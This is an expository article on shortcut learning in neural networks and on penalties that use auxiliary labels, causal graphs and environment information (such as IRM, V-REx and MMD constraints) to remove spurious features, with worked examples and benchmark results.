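# Regularisation with auxiliary information against shortcut learning in neural networks

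## Shortcut features and why extra information is needed

Shortcut learning is the tendency of machine-learning models, especially neural networks, to solve a task using a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but not in the conditions where the model is later used. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) collected the standard cases in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. Image classifiers recognised cows on grassland but missed them on beaches. A network that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays did well on scans from the hospitals that had supplied its training data, but surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, which helped it predict pneumonia because rates of the disease differ between hospitals. One family of remedies uses regularisation, which adds a term to the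 quantity that training minimises. These methods compute the term from information about the data beyond the inputs and the right answers.

A neural network is a function with a large number of adjustable weights. It takes an input X, such as the pixels of a photograph, and returns a prediction of a label Y, such as the kind of bird. The training loss measures how badly the predictions fit the known labels, averaged over the training examples. For classification it is usually the log-loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct label, so a confident error costs a great deal and a confident correct answer almost nothing. Training changes the weights in many small steps, each in the direction that lowers the loss; the procedure is called gradient descent. Most of the network's layers turn X into an internal vector, the representation φ(X), and the last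 layers, h, compute the prediction from that vector, so the whole network is f(X) = h(φ(X)). A penalty is a second term in the sum:

total loss = training loss + λ × penalty

The more the network violates a stated requirement, the larger the penalty. The designer chooses the penalty's strength, λ, which sets how much extra training loss is acceptable to meet the requirement.

A *shortcut feature* is an input feature that predicts the label in the training data but whose link to the label changes when the model is used. An *intended feature* is one that the task's designers want the model to rely on, and whose link to the label holds across the relevant conditions. The literature uses these terms more loosely. According to *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026), the field still lacks a unified formal definition, and any such definition has to compare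 features with one another. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) defines shortcuts relative to the task. The task's designers specify the relevant features, any correlation between the label and another feature is spurious, and a shortcut occurs when a model bases its decisions on a spurious correlation.

### A thousand bird photographs

In an example dataset of 1,000 photographs, half show waterbirds and half show landbirds. The label Y is the kind of bird, and the shortcut label V is the background, water or land.

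| | Water background | Land background |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbird | 450 | 50 |
| Landbird | 50 | 450 |

This is a simplified form of Waterbirds, a common benchmark in research on shortcuts. A classifier that uses only the background, and predicts "waterbird" wherever there is water, is right on 900 photographs, or 90%. On a balanced test set, with 250 photographs in each cell, it scores 50%, the same as random guessing. On an inverted test set, where the cell counts of 450 and 50 are swapped, it scores 10%.

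A classifier that uses only the bird has the same accuracy on all three sets. Makar, Packer and colleagues (2022) aim for this property in *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels*. They consider every data set that differs from the training data only in how V depends on Y, and look for the predictor with the lowest loss among those whose expected loss is the same on all of these sets.

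### Does the background add anything?

Suppose first that fog hides the bird in 400 of the 1,000 photographs, affecting the same proportion of each of the four cells. In the 600 clear photographs, the bird determines the label. In the foggy ones, the background is the only clue, and it matches the label nine times in ten.

| Rule | Training distribution | Balanced | Inverted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background only | 90% | 50% | 10% |
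| Bird where visible, coin toss in fog | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Bird where visible, background in fog | 96% | 80% | 64% |

Here the shortcut adds accuracy that the intended feature cannot. A rule that uses only the bird can be at most 80% accurate, so removing the background must lower accuracy by 16 points on data like the training data. The rule that falls back on the background in fog is more accurate as long as the background is right more than half the time. The two rules tie on the balanced set, and the bird-only rule wins by 16 points on the inverted set. If the correlation holds or merely weakens in use, removing the background does not improve accuracy. The pneumonia classifier is probably a case of this kind, since a hospital's share of pneumonia patients is real evidence about an ambiguous scan as long as the scan comes from that hospital.

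Now suppose there is no fog. The bird determines the label in every photograph, so the background V adds no information once the bird is known, and P(Y | bird, V) = P(Y | bird). The best possible rule on the training distribution already ignores the background. Removing the shortcut therefore need not reduce accuracy on that distribution, although a poorly designed penalty still can, because bird and background are correlated in the data and the penalty may suppress both.

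In *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) observed that many earlier theoretical accounts covered only the foggy case, in which a classifier needs the shortcut to maximise accuracy. Networks also fail in the clear case, where the shortcut is not needed. Nagarajan and colleagues showed this with a task of separating handwritten digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. They represented the digits in a form that a linear rule could separate perfectly, then added one coordinate for background colour. As they strengthened the link between colour and class in training, accuracy fell steadily on test data with the link reversed.

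The usual explanation is that the shortcut is easier to learn. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) distinguishes a feature's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the training labels) from its availability (how easily a network can extract it from the input). In experiments with two features that the researchers controlled, networks relied too heavily on the more available feature, even when it was less predictive.

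Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, worked out how this happens in a set-up very similar to the bird photographs. Each input has 300 coordinates: one holds the label (+1 or −1), one holds the shortcut (+1 or −1, multiplied by 10), and the other 298 hold random noise. The shortcut agrees with the label with probability 90% in the 1,000 training examples and 10% in the test examples. A linear classifier could score 100% on both sets by using only the label coordinate. Instead, after 50,000 passes through the data, the trained classifier was right on every training example but on fewer than 40% of the test examples. Its test accuracy was about 90% on examples where the shortcut agreed with the label and about 30% on the rest.

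The reason is that gradient descent approaches a particular solution when many are perfect. An example's margin is its label (+1 or −1) times the classifier's score. On data that a linear rule can separate, training on the log-loss tends toward the rule with the smallest weights that gives every example a margin of at least 1. Let *a* be the weight on the bird coordinate and *b* the weight on the background coordinate. The ordinary photographs require *a* + 10*b* ≥ 1, and the exceptions, such as waterbirds on land, require *a* − 10*b* ≥ 1. With only these two coordinates, the smallest solution is *a* = 1, *b* = 0, so the classifier ignores the background. Nagarajan and colleagues used this four-point case to show why the failure is puzzling.

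The argument fails when the inputs also contain noise. The exceptions are few, so weights fitted to their particular noise can correct the score for each one, and then *b* can be positive and *a* small. This keeps the weights small, because a weight of 0.1 on the background moves the score as far as a weight of 1 on the bird but has a hundredth of the squared size. Puli and colleagues proved that with few enough exceptions, enough noise coordinates and a large enough scaling factor, the smallest-weight rule depends more on the shortcut than on the intended feature, even when the model has fewer weights than training examples. In the bird example, the classifier relies on the background for the 900 and memorises the 100 exceptions. A small two-layer neural network failed in the same way.

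The experimenters chose the factor of 10 that makes the shortcut easy to learn, so the experiment does not show how available backgrounds are in real photographs. Some dependence on the shortcut can also be harmless. With 200 coordinates instead of 300, Puli and colleagues trained a classifier that gave the shortcut positive weight and still scored 100% on the test set.

### What inputs and labels leave open

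Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules fit such data perfectly: shape, position, and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. The network learned position, and its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers moved the shapes around. New test images from the same source would not have revealed this, because all three rules classify them correctly. Nothing in the images and labels identifies shape as the intended rule, even though it seems obvious to people. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* points out that if the bird photographs were used for a task about habitat, the background would be the relevant feature and the bird the spurious one.

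The 100 exceptions among the bird photographs do provide some evidence. If the photographs are all clear, a rule based on the bird reaches 100% accuracy on held-out photographs from the same source, and a rule based on the background does not. Puli's linear classifier would score about 84% on such data (90% on nine-tenths of it, 30% on the rest). But a designer who sees 84% cannot tell whether a shortcut or fog caused the errors. In fog, the most accurate rule on held-out data is the one that uses the background, so held-out accuracy favours the shortcut. Collecting 100,000 photographs in the same proportions would not change which rule is most accurate.

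Ordinary regularisation can't distinguish the shortcut from the intended feature either. The most common penalty, weight decay, is the sum of the squared weights, so it treats a weight on the bird the same as a weight on the background. Puli and colleagues added weight decay to their linear task, this time with 800 coordinates. At a strength of 10⁻⁸, test accuracy rose to about 50%, which is chance. Weaker decay changed little, and stronger decay made accuracy worse than no decay. They attribute these results to weight decay favouring the feature that needs only a small weight, which in this task is the shortcut.

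The same paper contains counter-evidence. CelebA is a set of celebrity portraits where the task is to recognise blond hair and gender is the shortcut. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy in the worst of the four groups that hair colour and gender define. On this measure, a combination of high learning rate (the size of the training steps) and strong weight decay did more than 20 points better than another combination. The best such model reached 72.8%, but Puli and colleagues selected it by worst-group accuracy on validation data, which requires gender labels. When they selected by hair-colour labels alone, ordinary training averaged 57.5%. Both figures are means of two runs with a wide spread, but the gap suggests that much of the benefit of tuning came from using the shortcut labels.

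A penalty that uses V can be far more selective than weight decay, which shrinks the weights in every direction. For a linear model, Makar and colleagues showed that their penalty restricts the weights only along the difference between the average input with V = water and the average input with V = land, taken on balanced data. Computing this direction requires V.

A network cannot, in general, learn to separate bird from background from images alone. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved this in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, a study of methods that try to give each underlying factor of the data its own part of φ without any labels. If the images come from two or more statistically independent factors z, then there are infinitely many one-to-one maps f such that f(z) has exactly the same distribution as z, while every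 coordinate of f(z) depends on every coordinate of z. For example, if z₁ and z₂ are independent bell-curve factors of equal spread, then (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and (z₁ − z₂)/√2 are also independent bell curves of the same spread, and each mixes both originals. The same images could therefore have come from z or from f(z). A method that receives only images cannot tell which, and a representation that separates the factors of one mixes the factors of the other.

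The theorem allows success only if both the model and the data have some helpful built-in structure, but the experiments were discouraging even so. Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models with six methods that each add a label-free penalty to the loss. The random starting point and the settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and the researchers found no way to pick out the good models without the true factor labels. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020) extended the study to over 14,000 models on eight data sets and reached the same conclusion.

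The result does not strictly cover shortcut learning, where the factors are correlated and the network receives Y. Makar and colleagues cite it by analogy as a reason for extra supervision. The analogy is fair, because in 900 of the 1,000 photographs Y fits the bird and the background equally well.

### Kinds of auxiliary information

Auxiliary information is anything known about the training data beyond inputs and task labels. Training uses it, and prediction afterwards needs only X. It comes in several kinds:

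- Shortcut labels (V) record the shortcut's value for each example, such as "water" or "land" for each bird photograph.
- Environment labels (E) record where or how someone collected an example, such as the hospital that took an X-ray.
- Marked regions show which part of an input matters or does not, for instance an outline around the bird.
- Matched pairs are two inputs that differ in the shortcut and agree in the label: one cut-out bird, pasted once onto a lake and once onto a field.
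- Knowledge of causal features is an estimate of how much a change in a feature would change the label. Repainting the background turns no landbird into a waterbird, so the effect of the background is zero.

Types of auxiliary information differ in how much prior knowledge they require. Someone who labels image backgrounds must already suspect that the background is a shortcut. The hospital where an X-ray was taken is usually recorded, even if nobody has considered that metal tokens in the image could be a shortcut. However, the hospital's name does not identify the shortcut. It only divides the examples into groups, and the shortcut's link to the label may differ between them.

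Researchers use the word "disentangling" for two ways of handling such information. The first is removal, which means that φ should carry no information about V, so that nobody could recover the background from the representation. Makar and colleagues aim at this through an independence that they derive from a causal graph, a diagram of which variables influence which. The second is separate storage, in which one part of φ holds the bird, another part holds the background, and h predicts from the first part alone. Locatello's theorem concerns this second sense. Removal makes the representation useless for a later task about habitat, whereas a split representation still serves that task but protects the bird classifier only if no information about the background gets into the part that h uses.

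## Choosing which independence to enforce

A designer who has shortcut labels can remove the shortcut from the representation in two ways. *Overall independence*, written φ(X) ⊥ V, requires the representation to carry no information about the shortcut. *Label-conditional independence*, φ(X) ⊥ V | Y, requires this only among examples that share a label. For example, someone who already knows which kind of bird a photograph shows learns nothing more about the background from φ(X).

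Neither the label-conditional constraint nor the overall one implies the other, and the two rarely hold together. If Y has two values and is correlated with V, a representation that satisfies both constraints must also be independent of Y, which makes it useless for the task. The designer therefore has to choose one. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) showed in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* that the right choice depends on the causal structure that generated the data.

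### Reading an independence off a causal graph

A causal graph has one node per variable and an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. Under a rule called d-separation, two variables are independent if every path between them is closed. A path can follow arrows in either direction, and whether it is open depends on the variables along it. A variable B in the middle of a chain (A → B → D) or a fork (A ← B → D) leaves the path open, and fixing B, which means comparing only examples with the same value of B, closes it. If B is a *collider*, where two arrows meet (A → B ← D), the path is closed, and fixing B opens it. For example, flat batteries and empty tanks are unrelated among cars in general, but among cars that won't start, one with a full tank probably has a flat battery.

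Let C stand for the intended features, which nobody observes directly. In the bird photographs, the kind of bird determines how the bird looks, and bird and background together determine the pixels:

Y → C → X ← V, with Y and V correlated by some other route

Two paths connect C and V. The path through X is closed because X is a collider. The path from C back to Y and on to V is open, but conditioning on Y closes it. Hence C ⊥ V | Y, although C and V are dependent overall. For example, a webbed foot makes a lake in the background more likely, because waterbirds mostly appear in front of water. Once the bird is known to be a waterbird, the foot gives no further information about the background. Since φ is meant to behave like C, it should satisfy the label-conditional constraint.

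For the opposite case, Veitch and colleagues consider a model that predicts whether shoppers will vote a product review helpful. The voters read the text first, so the text causes the label Y. The intended feature C might be the quality of the writing, and the shortcut V is whether the review is positive. The kind of product, U, influences both V and Y. For example, book reviews may be more positive than other reviews, and book buyers may vote reviews helpful more often.

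C → Y ← U → V, and C → X ← V

Now both paths between C and V are closed, because each contains a collider (Y on one, X on the other). C and V are therefore marginally independent (C ⊥ V). Conditioning on Y opens the path on which Y is the collider, so the label-conditional constraint fails for the features that the model should use.

In a hypothetical set of 400 reviews, half are positive book reviews and half are negative clothing reviews, and half of the reviews in each group are well written.

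| Helpful reviews | Positive (books) | Negative (clothing) |
|---|---|---|
| Well written | 100 of 100 | 50 of 100 |
| Badly written | 50 of 100 | 0 of 100 |

Writing quality is independent of sentiment in the whole set, but not among the 200 helpful reviews. Of these, 100 of the 150 positive reviews are well written, compared with all 50 of the negative ones, because negative reviews were voted helpful only if they were well written. A classifier that uses writing quality alone is right on 300 reviews, or 75%. It satisfies overall independence but violates the label-conditional constraint. A rule based on writing quality alone can satisfy the label-conditional constraint only by treating good and bad writing alike, which reduces its accuracy to 50%.

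Veitch and colleagues derive both constraints from a stricter requirement, *counterfactual invariance*. Write X(v) for the input that would have arisen had V been v and everything else the same. A classifier f is counterfactually invariant if f(X(v)) = f(X(v′)) for all values v and v′. Nobody can check this directly, because an ordinary data set contains only one version of each example. The two independences follow from it, and a designer can measure and penalise violations of them. Both also have a history in fairness research, where V is a protected attribute such as sex, overall independence is called *demographic parity*, and label-conditional independence is called *equalised odds*.

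### Four relations and two causal directions

In *Modeling the Data-Generating Process Is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Kaur, Kıcıman and Sharma (2022) sorted shortcuts by their relation to the label. An *independent* shortcut has no correlation with the label, though its values may change once the model is in use. A *causal* one is an effect of the label, as in Waterbirds, whose makers chose each background to suit the bird. A *confounded* one shares a cause with the label. A *selected* one is correlated with the label because both influenced which examples entered the data. Veitch and colleagues give the example of a data set limited to films with at least 100 reviews. Most romantic comedies get that many, but among horror films only the excellent ones do.

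The table combines the results of the two papers.

| Relation of V to Y | Intended features produce the label (C → Y) | Label produces the intended features (Y → C) |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | φ ⊥ V and φ ⊥ V given Y both hold | φ ⊥ V and φ ⊥ V given Y both hold |
| Causal (Y → V) | φ ⊥ V given Y | φ ⊥ V given Y |
| Confounded (Y ← U → V) | **φ ⊥ V** | φ ⊥ V given Y |
| Selected (Y → S ← V) | φ ⊥ V given Y | φ ⊥ V given Y |

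The entries follow from the path rule. For a causal shortcut, the path C → Y → V is a chain, and fixing Y closes it. For a selected shortcut, S records whether an example entered the data. S is a collider, and it is already fixed because the data contain only selected examples. Fixing S opens the path between C and V, and fixing Y closes it again. In the right-hand column, the arrow points from Y to C, so Y is never a collider on a path between C and V, and fixing it is always correct.

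The causal direction changes only the confounded row, but the two papers seem to contradict each other if it is ignored. In their main result, Kaur and colleagues prescribe overall independence for a confounded shortcut. Veitch and colleagues prescribe the label-conditional constraint whenever the label produces the features, whether or not the data are confounded. When Kaur and colleagues reversed the arrow between C and Y in a supplement, they reached the same answer as Veitch and colleagues.

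Veitch and colleagues prove the selected entry in the left-hand column only when there is no confounding and the association is *purely spurious*. An association is purely spurious if the part of the input that V does not affect would be enough to predict Y without the selection effect.

When the data come from several environments, the intended features may also vary between them. One hospital may see more women than another, for example. This variation opens a new path between C and V through E, so the constraint must hold within each environment. The condition φ ⊥ V | Y then becomes φ ⊥ V | Y, E, and φ ⊥ V becomes φ ⊥ V | E. Kaur and colleagues recommend the within-environment versions when the designer is unsure whether the intended features vary, because they are correct either way.

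### The price of the wrong constraint

Of the 1,000 bird photographs, 500 have a water background and 500 have a land background. Waterbirds appear in 450 of the water photographs and 50 of the land photographs, so a perfect classifier labels 90% of the water photographs and 10% of the land photographs "waterbird". Its predictions are correlated with the background, which violates overall independence.

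How accurate can a classifier be if it satisfies that constraint? It must answer "waterbird" on the same share *p* of both groups. On the water photographs it gives that answer 500*p* times where 450 would be right, so it makes at least |450 − 500*p*| errors. On the land photographs it makes at least |500*p* − 50| errors. For any *p* between 0.1 and 0.9, the two minimums add up to

(450 − 500*p*) + (500*p* − 50) = 400,

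and outside that range the total is higher. At least 400 of the 1,000 answers are wrong, so no classifier that satisfies overall independence exceeds 60% accuracy on the training data. The background alone gives 90%.

A classifier that satisfies the constraint can reach 60% accuracy only by using the background. When *p* = 0.5, the best such classifier correctly classifies all 50 waterbirds on land but only 250 of the 450 on water. Likewise, it correctly classifies all 50 landbirds on water but only 250 of the 450 on land. Its predictions for each kind of bird still depend on the background, which is the dependence the penalty was supposed to remove, but now in the opposite direction. A classifier that uses only the bird can satisfy the constraint only by predicting "waterbird" equally often for both kinds of bird, which gives 50% accuracy.

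The label-conditional constraint does not have this drawback here. The perfect classifier satisfies it because, on both water and land backgrounds, it predicts "waterbird" for 100% of waterbirds and 0% of landbirds. The background-only classifier violates it because it predicts "waterbird" for 100% of waterbirds on water but 0% of those on land.

When both backgrounds are equally common, the ceiling on accuracy is 100% minus half the gap between the two shares of waterbirds. Here the gap is 80 points, so the ceiling is 60%. With shares of 70% and 30%, the ceiling would be 80%, and a designer might well attribute the lost accuracy to the difficulty of the task. The ceiling disappears if the designer first rebalances the data so that label and background are uncorrelated, which is how Makar and colleagues can use overall independence.

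The calculation also gives a quick way to check whether the odd cell in the table is plausible. If the intended features fully determine the label, then C ⊥ V would imply Y ⊥ V, and there would be no correlation. Overall independence can therefore suit a correlated shortcut only where the intended features do not fully determine the label, as with writing quality and helpful votes. If experts can predict the label almost perfectly from the intended features, overall independence is almost certainly the wrong constraint.

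In 2021 Veitch and colleagues tested the two constraints on BERT, an early language model. They fine-tuned it with a penalty on the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance explained in the next section, between the distributions of its predictions. In one test, the model predicted star ratings from clothing reviews, a setting in which the label produces the text. They planted a shortcut by altering "the" and "a" (for example, to "thexxxxx") in reviews with V = 1, then switched the planted marks and counted how many predictions changed. Under the label-conditional penalty, which matches this causal direction, the share of predictions that changed fell to 1.4%. The lowest share under the overall penalty was 2.8%, and strong overall penalties led to very low accuracy on the original distribution.

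Another test on the same reviews used naturally occurring sentiment as the shortcut for predicting whether a product was clothing. Swapping positive and negative adjectives changed the predictions of models trained with the overall penalty more than those of models trained without any penalty. The bird photograph calculation suggests that this happens because a model under the wrong constraint can gain accuracy by using the shortcut in reverse. When the task was instead to predict helpfulness, where the text causes the label, the overall penalty gave the best accuracy on test sets with a different correlation.

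Another test used MNLI, a set of sentence pairs whose labels include "contradiction". Crowd workers wrote the second sentence to fit a given label and often used a negation word for contradictions, so "not" became a shortcut to that label. The label-conditional penalty clearly raised accuracy on the worst-performing combination of label and negation, but slightly lowered overall accuracy. The overall penalty gave no improvement. In this test and both review-sentiment tests, the causal graph correctly predicted which penalty would work better.

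### Constraints that use environment labels

Designers who lack shortcut labels may still know the environment E of each example. They could substitute E for V and require φ ⊥ E or φ ⊥ E | Y. Veitch and colleagues warn against treating E and V as the same kind of variable. If V is a review's star rating and E is the website it came from, the prediction doesn't need to stay fixed when the website changes. They regard it as essentially a coincidence when the same independence condition is right for both variables.

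*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky et al., 2019) raised another objection to requiring φ ⊥ E, which is that the intended features may be distributed differently in each environment. In its example, X₁ is normally distributed with variance σ², Y is X₁ plus noise of variance σ², and X₂ is Y plus noise of variance 1. σ² is 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. X₁ causes Y, so it is the feature to use, but φ ⊥ E would rule it out because its distribution differs between environments. The relation between X₁ and Y stays the same, and a regression of Y on X₁ alone has coefficient 1 in both environments. A regression on both variables puts weights of about 0.09 on X₁ and 0.91 on X₂ when σ² is 10, and about 0.05 and 0.95 when it is 20.

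This leads to a third constraint, Y ⊥ E | φ, which requires that the environment add no information about the label once φ is known. For example, suppose bird photographs come from two countries, and the background matches the bird 80% of the time in one and 90% in the other. If φ encodes the background, the constraint fails, because a water background means an 80% chance of a waterbird in one country and a 90% chance in the other. The constraint is satisfied if φ encodes the bird instead. The only auxiliary information the designer needs is the country each photograph came from.

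The constraint depends on causal assumptions of its own. When the label causes the features, as a disease causes a shadow on a scan, a patient with a given faint shadow is more likely to have the disease in a hospital where the disease is more common. If the label's frequency differs between environments in this way, even the intended features violate the constraint unless they fully determine the label.

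*Invariant risk minimisation* (IRM) looks for a φ on which one and the same last layer h is optimal in every environment. For the log-loss, the optimal last layer returns the probability of each label given φ, so a shared optimum means that these probabilities agree. Solving the problem exactly would require a separate optimisation in each environment at every step of training. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore proposed a shortcut of their own, IRMv1. Multiply the network's output by a number *w*, fixed at 1, and let R_e be the average loss in environment *e*. The penalty is

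Σ_e (slope of R_e(*w* · f) with respect to *w*, at *w* = 1)².

If the network's output is right for an environment, rescaling it cannot lower the loss there, so the slope is zero. Suppose a background classifier, trained on equal numbers of photographs from both countries, gives any bird in front of water an 85% probability of being a waterbird. It is overconfident in the first country and underconfident in the second. The loss would fall in the first country if *w* were smaller and in the second if it were larger, so both slopes add to the penalty.

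*V-REx*, from *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020), uses a simpler penalty, the variance of the losses R_e across environments. The background classifier is wrong on 20% of photographs in one country and 10% in the other, so its losses differ. A bird classifier does equally well in both. This reasoning fails when one environment is inherently harder. If the second country has more fog, the bird classifier also has unequal losses, and the penalty pushes the network to do worse where the view is clear. The paper reports that V-REx does poorly on simulated data with this property, while IRM succeeds.

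The standard test is coloured MNIST, where the task is to tell handwritten digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. A quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, so the digit's shape agrees with the label 75% of the time. Each digit is red or green, and the colour agrees with the label 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other and 10% in the test environment. The V-REx paper reported test accuracies of 17.1% for training without a penalty, 66.9% for IRM and 68.7% for V-REx, against a best possible 75%. It also noted that results in this comparison came from tuning on the test set. The advantage disappeared in DomainBed, a benchmark suite where the researchers chose settings using held-out data from the training environments. On its version of coloured MNIST, the scores were 52.0% without a penalty, 51.8% for IRM and 52.1% for V-REx, and on three sets of ordinary images neither method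 was consistently better than no penalty.

There are theoretical reasons to expect invariance penalties to fail. Arjovsky and colleagues proved that invariance across the training environments carries over to new ones for linear representations, provided the number of training environments grows with the dimension of the input, but they could not prove a counterpart for nonlinear networks. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) describes how a flexible representation can defeat the penalty. It matches the best invariant classifier on nearly all of the training inputs, which makes the penalty tiny, and the unpenalised classifier everywhere else, including on test data far from the training data. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, found that IRMv1 can miss the intended invariance even on very simple problems close to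 those that motivated it, and can then do worse than no penalty. These failures occur even with unlimited data, and sampling error makes them worse.

A model can also satisfy the constraint by ignoring the input. *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022) reports that IRMv1 had an average loss of 0.69, in both training and testing, on two versions of coloured MNIST. This equals the loss from always guessing 50% (ln 2). When the researchers imposed the constraint with a different optimisation method, the test loss on one version fell to 0.47, so the training procedure was partly responsible.

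*Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) concludes that IRMv1 does not reliably achieve invariance and overfits when there are few training environments, and proposes extending the penalty to simulate more varied ones. *From Objectives to What Models Learn* (2026) analyses a model in which the weight on a feature is a product of two layers' weights, β = *w*θ. The training loss contains a term in β, while the lowest-order term in the IRMv1 penalty is in β². With both layer weights at 0.01, β is 10⁻⁴ and β² is 10⁻⁸. Training often begins with small weights, so the penalty can have little influence on which features' weights start to grow. The same holds for V-REx if an output of zero gives equal losses in all environments. In tests of the recommender system *RMBRec* (2026), the variance of losses, which V-REx penalises, gave the best results of three penalties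 of this family. That is a single application with types of user behaviour as environments, so it is weak evidence about image shortcuts.

### No single constraint fits every data set

Kaur and colleagues proved that the right constraint depends on the causal structure. They first showed that a classifier must satisfy every independence that C satisfies in the graph, or its loss will change on some data set that differs from the training data only in how V depends on Y. They then compared the constraints for the four relations. Overall independence is wrong for causal and selected shortcuts, and the label-conditional constraint is wrong for confounded ones when the features produce the label. No constraint is valid in all four cases. Any method that always enforces the same constraint cannot give equal loss across these changes on some data set, even if there is only one shortcut.

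The environment-based constraint can also fail under selection. If E influences V, and both V and Y influence selection S, then the path E → V → S ← Y is open because S is fixed. Conditioning on C does not close this path unless C determines the label.

In their own method, Causally Adaptive Constraint Minimization, the user specifies how each shortcut relates to the label. The method then looks up the matching constraint and penalises violations with MMD. The researchers tested it in 2022 on coloured MNIST, on MNIST with the digits rotated by 15° and 60° in training and by 90° in testing, and on a combination of the two. Colour is a causal shortcut here and rotation an independent one. The figures are accuracies in the test environment.

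| Method | Colour | Rotation | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 30.9% | 61.9% | 25.2% |
| IRM | 50.0% | 61.2% | 39.6% |
| V-REx | 30.3% | 62.1% | 23.3% |
| φ ⊥ E, with MMD | 29.7% | 62.2% | 24.1% |
| φ ⊥ E given Y, with MMD | 29.4% | 62.3% | 32.2% |
| Adaptive constraint | 70.4% | 62.4% | 54.1% |

IRM scores 50.0%, with a standard error of 0.1, which is what a network that ignores its input would score. On rotation, where overall independence is correct and every method had the same information, the methods score nearly the same.

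The gap on colour is weaker evidence for choosing the right constraint than it appears, because the methods also received different information. According to the supplement, the competing methods received the images and the environment labels, while the adaptive method also received the colour of each digit. The comparison of 70.4% with 50.0% therefore measures the combined effect of the shortcut labels and the constraint. The penalty on φ ⊥ E given Y, which has the right form but uses the wrong variable, did no better than no penalty.

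An experiment on small NORB, a set of photographs of toys in five categories, gives a cleaner comparison. The researchers made lighting a causal shortcut, correlated with the category at 0.9 and 0.95 in the training environments and uncorrelated with it in the test environment. They then varied only the constraint and kept the lighting labels available throughout.

| Constraint on small NORB | Test accuracy |
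|---|---|
| None | 65.5% |
| φ ⊥ V | 72.7% |
| φ ⊥ V given E | 76.2% |
| φ ⊥ V given Y | 79.7% |
| φ ⊥ V given Y and E | 85.4% |

Even the wrong constraints improved on no penalty here, and conditioning on the label raised accuracy by 7 to 9 points. Conditioning on the environment added nearly 6 more, because the environments contain different toys and so differ in the intended features. On coloured MNIST, where the digits in each environment come from the same distribution, conditioning on E as well as Y changed accuracy only from 69.7% to 70.4%. The wrong constraint was also more sensitive to λ. As the researchers raised λ from 1 to 100, accuracy under φ ⊥ V given E fell below 40%, while accuracy under the correct constraint stayed about the same. The researchers tuned their settings on data from the test distribution, which hides this sensitivity, and a designer without such data could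 easily choose a bad λ.

Swapping the roles of the two shortcuts, so that the method treated lighting as independent and camera angle as causal, reduced accuracy on the version of small NORB with both shortcuts from 69.6% to 65.1%. Accuracy with no penalty was 64.0%. On artificial data for causal, confounded and selected shortcuts, each constraint did best in the cases listed for it in the table.

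The results on Waterbirds are less clear. All methods received the background labels, and worst-group accuracy was 66.0% without a penalty and 84.5% for the adaptive method. But a standard MMD method that used the background as its environment label and conditioned on Y reached 77.0%, although it enforced essentially the same constraint as the adaptive method. Adversarial training, in which a second network is trained to predict the background from φ, reached 78.5% with overall independence, the wrong constraint. Implementation details therefore account for several percentage points. For example, Kaur and colleagues report that they applied their penalty to the network's output scores instead of φ because this gave better accuracy.

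The competing methods also received full shortcut information on a harder version of Waterbirds, with added darkness in training and rain in testing. The best competitor scored 57.7%, and the adaptive method scored 70.5% in the main results. The table for this comparison lists 84.5% for the adaptive method, but that is its figure for the ordinary Waterbirds. The adaptive method still does better, though by a smaller margin than on colour, and the methods differ in more than the constraint.

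### Finding out which relation holds

Part of the choice can rest on data. A statistical test of whether V and Y are independent separates the independent relation from the other three. Distinguishing those three is harder. Kaur and colleagues give a procedure that works if the designer has observed all the shortcuts, all the correlated ones are of the same type, and the intended features have the same distribution in every environment:

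- If Y ⊥ E | V, the shortcut is selected.
- If not, but X ⊥ E | V, Y, it is causal.
- If neither holds, it is confounded.

Colliders are again the reason. The environment E influences the shortcut V. In the causal and confounded graphs, V is a collider between E and Y, so conditioning on V makes them dependent, whereas in the selected graph it separates them. Conditioning on Y as well then separates X from E in the causal graph but opens another path between them in the confounded one.

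Once the intended features vary between environments, the three relations can produce the same patterns, and the designer has to choose between them using knowledge of how the data were generated. The procedure also assumes that C causes Y. Veitch and colleagues insist that the causal direction is a matter of domain knowledge, and it can be debatable. For example, a photograph's label might be the species that produced the feathers or the verdict of an annotator who looked at them. The choice of constraint depends on this direction when the shortcut is confounded, but not for Waterbirds, where the background is an effect of the label and both columns of the table list the same constraint.

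Kaur and colleagues classified several public data sets to show that the question can usually be answered. In a collection of tissue slides, the hospital affects the staining but is not correlated with the presence of a tumour, so they class it as independent. They class negation words in MNLI as causal, and mentions of demographic groups in online comments rated for toxicity as confounded. The judgement is harder for satellite images, where some regions have too many images of certain land uses because those images were easy to collect. Kaur and colleagues call this confounding rather than selection because nobody picked images by their label. People assign the land-use labels by looking at the images, so calling it confounding changes the independence to enforce from label-conditional to overall.

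A designer who can't decide which constraint to use can train with each candidate and compare the results on a balanced test set, if there are enough examples to build one. In the experiments above, the wrong constraint often caused a sharp loss of accuracy as λ grew. Such a loss is only a warning sign, because the right constraint also lowers training accuracy when the shortcut carries real information.

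### How a classifier can pass and still use the shortcut

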